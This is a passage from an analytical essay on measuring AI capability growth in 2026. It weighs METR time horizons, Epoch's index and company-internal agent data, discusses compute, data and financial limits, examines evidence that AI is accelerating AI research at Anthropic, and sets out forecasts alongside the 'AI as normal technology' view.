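METR's tasks come almost entirely from software and related fields. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks in a single scale, which makes it less dependent on any one set of tasks. Each model has one capability number, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

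Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that together best reproduce the published scores. Few models have scores on every benchmark, but the method needs only enough overlap to link them. If an old model and a newer model have scores on the same easy benchmark, and the newer model and a current model have scores on the same hard benchmark, the method can place all three on one scale.

The scale's zero and the size of a point are conventions. Expected scores would stay the same if 100 were added to every C and D, or if every C and D were doubled and every slope halved. A model with 165 points therefore can't be called 10% more capable than one with 150. However, a difference in points predicts differences in scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, for instance, a five-point lead would raise an expected score of 50% to about 62%, but one of 90% only to about 94%.

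It is less clear whether five points is the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal units like this. Without them, researchers can say that one model is better than another, but not by how much, or whether progress is speeding up.

Whether AI progress looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability. A straight line on Epoch's index can therefore describe the same progress as an exponential curve in hours. For example, if the best score rose by 15 points a year while the horizon doubled every four months, five points would correspond to one doubling. METR found that an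 exponential fits its data much better than a straight line does, but it measured progress in hours of human work, so the finding doesn't show that intelligence or usefulness has grown exponentially.

Lewis's objection is strongest against claims about how fast general capability is growing. It is weaker against the time horizon, because an hour of skilled work has a meaning outside the test. An employer can at least say what it would be worth to have a machine do a week's work instead of a day's, if the week's work resembles the employer's own.

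### Tasks that are cleaner than real work

METR rejects the inference that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share METR's chart often suggest it. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't do everything a professional does in a working day, because METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have a result that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people, and many have no agreed measure of success. METR's times are also for somebody new to the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer, and a task that takes them two hours may take an experienced colleague much less.

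METR has tested how much some of these differences matter. Its original paper found that models did worse on messier tasks. METR (2025) later used both automatic tests and manual review to score AI solutions to 18 issues from open-source software projects. The projects' own maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. Models did substantially worse when people reviewed the work as a whole, since code that passes every test can still fall short of what a maintainer would accept.

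Training may widen this gap. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a computer can easily check success. Any task that a computer can grade for a benchmark can also be used for training. METR (2026) concluded in a January note that it is therefore hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overstate performance in real work. To build one, its staff would have to write more realistic exercises than the AI companies do.

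Software might also be unusual among fields, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied nearly the same formula to nine existing benchmarks, adjusting for lucky guesses in multiple-choice tests. The trends in other fields were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed widely. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so there is probably no single number for how long a task AI can do.

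Models do worst on work that calls for judgement, where nobody can check success quickly. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers rated them. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, but they suggest improvement from a low level. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

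### Results inside OpenAI and Google

The companies that build frontier models also use them for their own research, and in the autumn of 2026 they began to publish how often this works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November 18, has the most detailed figures. They cover tasks that researchers actually delegated to AI agents, and a task counts as a success only if the agent finished it without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results by task length:

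| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The average success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. As The Rundown AI points out, some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

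Agents completed more with human help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, in data OpenAI published in September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a small part of the agents' work. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report still complained about the agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

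METR's formula roughly converts these percentages into time horizons. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), the 50% horizon would have risen from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, and the 80% horizon from about 13 minutes to about 16. On these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trends, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third over the whole seven months. The 80% figures are shaky because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Still, agents seem to have improved far more at occasionally finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones.

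Google published comparable data on its staff's use of AI in the model card (technical summary) for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development work in which Claude does most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, and that Claude supplied some of the ratings. The share can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic withheld it.

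### Naam's critique and the replies

Three days after OpenAI's report, the technologist and author Ramez Naam (2026) used the company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to criticize extrapolations from METR's chart. In his comparison of horizons at 80% success, benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, implied horizons more than 100 times as long as those at either company.

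The gap was even larger for the best model available on September 1. Naam put its 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam concludes that AI is impressive but much less capable in real work than the charts suggest, and that the difference is growing. Naam thinks METR and the forecasters did their best without real-world data but should now change their minds.

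Naam, following other commentators, got the 26.7-hour figure by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons; METR did not measure it. One objection the post replies to is that the index may be the wrong measure for this. The conversion also depends on the accuracy of the horizons behind it, and METR considered those above 16 hours unreliable. The November update suggests that the converted figure is too high. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and the slope from the worked example applies, its 80% horizon is about eight hours. The comparisons for the same models are therefore better evidence, since they imply benchmark horizons of only six or seven hours.

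Critics also told Naam that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain why those two companies' results trail the best model in the world, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with others from the same company.

A more serious reply is that some of the tasks were impossible. People completed most of METR's tasks before any model tried them, but a researcher may give an agent a job that nobody could do, because the idea is wrong or the data doesn't exist. Impossible tasks lower the measured horizon most at high success rates. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent or person could reach 80% at any task length. If exactly a fifth of OpenAI's tasks in each group were impossible, agents would have completed 57.5% and about 44% of the possible ones. The 50% horizon would rise from about two hours to four, and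 the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 12.

METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, then a two-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors six hours. That threefold difference would reduce the remaining ratio from 12 to about 4. Both corrections are guesses, but plausible ones, and together they would remove most of the gap.

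Other biases make the agents look better. Researchers presumably delegate jobs they expect an agent to manage, so the agents succeed more often than they would on a random sample of the work. Naam is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a task AI can reliably finish in real research, though the size of the overstatement is uncertain by a factor of about ten. The evidence that the gap between benchmarks and real research is growing is weaker, because it comes from four months of results at 80% success, where impossible tasks distort the figures most. At 50% success, the horizons of OpenAI's agents seem to have grown at a pace closer to METR's.

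### Direction, rate and level

The rise in AI capability is about as well established as anything in the study of AI. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's internal success rates both rose during 2026, and models also appear to be improving at the judgement tasks they do worst on. Errors in the human completion times or a badly chosen scale could distort the size of the increase, but they are very unlikely to make a decline look like an increase.

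The growth rate is known fairly well only for software tasks that a computer can check. On these tasks, the time horizon has grown between fourfold and seventeenfold a year, and recent estimates are mostly sevenfold or more. These rates easily justify the word "fast" in the premise. The word "steadily" is more doubtful because the doubling time depends on the starting year, though departures from a steady trend have been towards faster growth. For ordinary professional work, the only evidence on the rate is a few companies' figures over a few months, with a changing mix of tasks.

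Much less is known about the absolute level of capability than about its growth rate. Depending on the tasks and the success rate required, the horizon of the best models in late 2026 is about a week, about two hours or about ten minutes. Extrapolating from past growth doesn't require a precise level, but some of the proposed laws do. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors propose milestones, and a regulator would have to decide whether a particular model had reached one. With present measures, two competent evaluators could disagree about the model's horizon by a factor of ten, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

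## Whether the growth will continue

The second premise is that AI capability will keep growing for some years. Measurements of past growth can't establish this by themselves, because two curves that both closely fit the past data can lead to vastly different forecasts.

Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and that the horizon has been doubling every four months. If the doubling continues, the horizon will reach 1,024 hours in two years, or roughly half a year of full-time work. But an S-shaped (logistic) curve also grows almost exponentially at first, before it slows and levels off. With a ceiling of 64 hours, such a curve could be:

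H = 64 / (1 + 3 × 2^(−t/4))

Here H is the horizon in hours and t is the number of months from now. The two projections compare as follows.

| Months from now | Exponential (hours) | S-shaped, ceiling of 64 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| −24 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| −12 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | 26 |
| 12 | 128 | 47 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 61 |

Before today the curves never differ by more than a third, which is far too little to detect with confidence intervals as wide as METR's. A year from now they differ by a factor of nearly three, so a government would have to wait about a year to see whether growth was slowing. If the ceiling were 640 hours instead of 64, the wait would be longer.

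METR prefers the exponential because it is simple and fits the data well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a note from February 2026, disputes this. METR had reported that S-shaped curves fitted to its data reach their inflection point, where growth begins to slow, only in the distant future. The note fits an S-shaped curve to newer data and puts that point in the past. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so even if it came as late as Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about twelve hours, the ceiling would be about 24 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is evidence against the note's curve, but not against an S-shaped curve with a higher ceiling.

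The doubling has precedents. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond took 53 technologies whose costs had clearly been falling, extrapolated each trend from various past dates, and compared the forecasts with what happened next. They modelled progress as a steady average rate plus random yearly shocks with lasting effects. On this model, the typical forecast error after τ years is proportional to √(τ + τ²/m), where m is the number of years of data behind the forecast. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the average rate. The actual errors matched the model well.

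METR's data cover about seven years, so by the formula, the typical error of a two-year forecast is 1.6 times the size of one year's shock. If a typical shock were one doubling, the forecast of 1,024 hours would become a range from about 340 to 3,100 hours. That range is wide, but even its low end is far above 16 hours. Farmer and Lafond's sample is weaker evidence of how often a trend stops altogether, because they chose technologies that had kept improving. They also studied costs, which may behave differently from abilities.

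### What drives the trend

Unlike a test score, a time horizon has no built-in maximum. Any ceiling would have to come from the way developers make models, so the causes of the growth are better evidence of whether it will continue than the shape of the curve is.

The best-understood cause is scale. Developers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss, which falls as predictions improve. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to a model's size and training data. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted:

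L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and D is how many tokens (words or parts of words) are in its training data. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. A further hundredfold increase in computing power lowers it to 1.75. Each hundredfold increase removes about half of the remaining avoidable loss (the part above 1.69), so each improvement is smaller than the last. Growth in capability has looked steady largely because developers have kept multiplying the inputs.

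Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Developers also need less compute to get the same result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. Multiplying the two rates gives at least a tenfold annual increase in effective compute, or a hundredfold increase in about two years. However, the efficiency figure is for matching a small, old model, and the gain for the most advanced models may be different.

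Post-training is a third cause, and probably the main reason that growth sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setting, which may be why progress there didn't accelerate.

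Some of this growth may not be repeatable. As long as reinforcement learning uses a small share of a company's compute, the company can expand it much faster than its total budget. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, notes that compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year, and gives a slowdown in 2026–27 as the best guess. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, when the time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

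### Limits on chips, power, data and money

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that electricity, chips and data would each allow by the end of the decade. Electricity was the tightest constraint, at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, followed by chips at 9 × 10^29 and data at 2 × 10^30. The largest runs passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so the electricity limit would allow a further increase of about two thousandfold, or nearly five more years of fivefold annual growth. These estimates are rough, but they give no physical reason to expect growth in training compute to stop before about 2030.

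This would require much larger power supplies. Epoch thought a single data-centre campus might have one to five gigawatts of power by 2030, and the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had a little under one. Spreading a training run over several sites would help, but it would mean moving huge amounts of data between them.

Chip supply is already growing more slowly than the largest training runs did. According to Epoch's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grows fivefold, that run's share of capacity doubles every year. If the largest run used 5% of the world's AI chips today, the largest run in four years would need 80% of them. Long before that,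 the company training it would run out of chips for its customers and its other experiments.

The supply of training text is also limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. Developers can respond by generating text with models or by training on tasks that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has let developers get more out of the same data. If so, data would not become the bottleneck. The outlook is better for code and mathematics than for work whose answers are hard to check.

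Money may run short first. By press estimates, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, and their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion. If their spending kept growing by 80% a year for four more years, it would reach almost $8 trillion a year, about a quarter of American GDP. Spending can't grow that fast for that long unless AI brings in enormous revenue or makes the economy much larger.

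Investors have begun to worry about this. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5%. Reuters attributed the fall partly to doubts about financing and returns (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Lower share prices make new capital more expensive, and a long slump would probably slow the growth in compute, though with a delay, because companies have already ordered many of the chips they will install in 2027. The fall isn't evidence that models have stopped improving, since share prices measure expected profits.

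### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

AI companies usually keep their loss figures secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for its base models (models before post-training) as part of a proposal that developers use such figures in shared safety standards. The figures are for log-perplexity, another name for loss. If a model gave every correct token the same probability p, its log-perplexity would be −ln p.

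OpenAI tested the models on text from its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the three models gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. These differences look small for models so unequal in ability. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but the loss doesn't indicate what they would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

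Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law with steadily growing compute, the decline should slow, so something other than ordinary growth in scale must have changed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes from the data that pretraining still yields gains, contrary to common belief.

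The two lines hide a long plateau in loss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Time horizons rose from minutes to hours over the same period, so capability can grow quickly even when loss hardly changes.

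In 2026, loss seems to have fallen much faster than before, while broader measures of capability stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they can use a long output. Predicting the next token well helps, but a model also has to turn thousands of tokens of reasoning into a better answer. If this is right, loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that capability is growing seven times faster.

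The steep fall may also reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described Spud, the model that ended this delay, as two years of research arriving together. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime, so the long-run average would be a better guide to future progress than the recent fall. That average was about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a score of 0.76 by the autumn of 2026.

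How soon OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.69 depends heavily on the rate. It would take about five months at 0.156 a year, nearly two years at 0.04, and more than three at 0.022. Critics have also questioned the measurements, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the score. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact.

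In December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a loss curve for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This curve also falls over time. Kaplan considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss doesn't capture anything that reinforcement learning adds.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

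If AI does a growing share of AI research, progress might continue even when money and chips become harder to get. The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

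METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

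The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, so that the broader comparison understates Anthropic's progress. The index is also becoming less informative, because Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks.

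METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, though it called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

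Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capability and safety work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Accepting the 80% figure in particular requires trusting METR's judgement, though none of this shows that METR is wrong.

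Anthropic's public statements were less definite. In August the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that in the private version of that document, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

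### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The acceleration at Anthropic may have a more ordinary cause, a boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that the progress of OpenAI's models on the Epoch index suddenly became about twice as fast in 2024. Most people attributed that to reasoning models, since the AI agents of the time were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. A later boost at Anthropic would also explain why the pace of progress across the industry has not doubled twice.

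*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relies on the unreleased models that METR could see. With public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at the old rate. The internal models make a lasting increase more likely and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a lasting increase, so the internal models' scores don't establish what caused it. METR thought that factors other than AI had influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies only to the current acceleration.

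Computing power for research further complicates the attribution. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use chips to test ideas on a smaller scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If effective labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute about 44% to AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

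This suggests that a shortage of chips or money would slow the feedback down. The feedback would still matter, though, since the company buys the extra chips partly because AI has made them more useful.

Reports of how much faster individual researchers work are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, which Anthropic also expected to be somewhat too high. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase in code alone implies that researchers became more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

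### When feedback sustains itself

The intelligence explosion that Good imagined requires progress to keep accelerating. If AI doubled the speed of research and then helped no further, progress would stay at twice its earlier pace. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

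Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and let C be capability. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The condition is then:

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Here e₁ is the effect of A on how fast researchers find further improvements. It is usually below one because researchers make the easy discoveries first. e₂ is the effect of C on that same speed, and e₃ is the effect of A on C. The product e₂e₃ measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms make better AI, which then finds better algorithms.

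If e₁ is 0.5 and the loop contributes 0.3, the total is 0.8. The percentage growth rate of efficiency then falls by about 13% each time efficiency doubles, and the acceleration fades. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the loop's contribution rises to 0.6, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises by about 7% with each doubling. This shift can happen without a dramatic event and without AI replacing every researcher. Even with AI doing all the research, progress could still slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find.

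In a rough estimate using the Epoch index, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each additional point of capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports from AI engineers implied about 9%. The gap is large, since over ten points 9% compounds to about 2.4 times and 15% to about four times. However, the gain per point had been rising, and the paper appeared before METR's assessment of Anthropic. In a July note on an earlier version that METR (2026) published, two of the economists wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

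The need for experiments may be the most important limit on growth. An AI system can write a thousand research proposals in a day, but testing them takes chips and time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far research labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, the two are substitutes, so a large increase in AI labour could drive progress even with a fixed supply of chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they are complements, so a shortage of chips would soon limit what extra AI labour could achieve. There isn't yet enough data to tell which model is right.

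The other main limit is judgement about which questions to pursue. Anthropic's results show that AI's research abilities are uneven. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup on code for training a small AI model. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In an open-ended safety project, Claude agents recovered 97% of a gap in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

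Anthropic also studied 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It asked models to suggest the next step, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. The share of suggestions judged better than the researcher's choice rose from 51% to 64% in about five months. The models had an advantage because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, so the improvement over time is more informative than the 64%.

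The need for human judgement could limit how much AI speeds up research. For example, if choosing directions and interpreting results takes 20% of a project, and AI makes the other 80% ten times faster, the whole project becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the other 80% took no time, the project would be only five times faster. Anthropic thinks that progress would accelerate even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because most advances come from many small experiments. That is probably right up to a point, but the gain would approach a limit unless AI also took over some of the judgement.

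A feedback loop could also be strong but narrow. Companies might build systems that are excellent at making AI training more efficient but much less capable at other valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a serious possibility. In that case, rapid progress on AI research benchmarks would be weak evidence of what AI could do in the rest of the economy.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

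METR's assessment led forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, to bring their predictions forward sharply (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. On November 10, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

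They combined METR's two estimates, a pace about twice the earlier one and an AI share of about 80%, into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. They then made several projections:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, without any further acceleration, gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty.
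- Extending the share of research that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. Requiring it also to match a smaller acceleration in May gives a later date.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the projections depend on data from one company over about a year. Several of them would move later if most of Anthropic's acceleration came from reinforcement learning or extra chips. Lifland and colleagues also could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong. A surprise of that size is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to trust the model less. A simpler model that Kwa built in February, before the new evidence, put 99% automation of AI research around 2032 (listed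 in METR's *Notes*). A change of several years after a single report shows how sensitive these forecasts are to new evidence.

The argument for regulation requires much less than this. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the figure in METR's first paper, a 16-hour horizon would still grow to about 170 hours in two years, or roughly a month of full-time work. Growth would fall well short of that only if progress in compute, algorithms and post-training slowed at about the same time, and none of the three showed clear signs of slowing in late 2026. Fast growth will therefore probably continue until 2028, even without any feedback from AI research. Growth beyond about 2030 is much less certain, because spending can't keep rising at its present rate. AI revenue would have to fund further expansion, or developers would have to find ways to make progress without it.

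## From capability on tests to power in the world

Even if AI keeps getting more capable until 2028 or later, AI and the people using it may not gain much more power. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case for this view. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025, and they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities for it.

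### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effects into stages. Invention produces the method, innovation turns it into products, and diffusion brings the products into general use. The legal review site Jotwell illustrates this with legal research. Creating a better language model is invention, building a research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. In Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay, diffusion has two parts, and each stage has its own measure and its own causes of delay:

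| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Models are capable but unreliable, and fitting them to real tasks takes work |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
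| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

Benchmark scores and time horizons belong in the top row. A model can pass the bar exam and still be of limited use to a law firm because, as Narayanan puts it, lawyers don't answer bar exam questions all day.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to check in advance. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand their road tests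 only as fast as safety allowed. The game-playing program AlphaZero, by contrast, needed only hours because it could practise against itself.

The essay also separates intelligence from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think people owe most of their power to tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. An AI system can act on the world only through the accounts, machines and money it has access to. People can limit that access to what a task requires, test the system before using it, and monitor it while it works.

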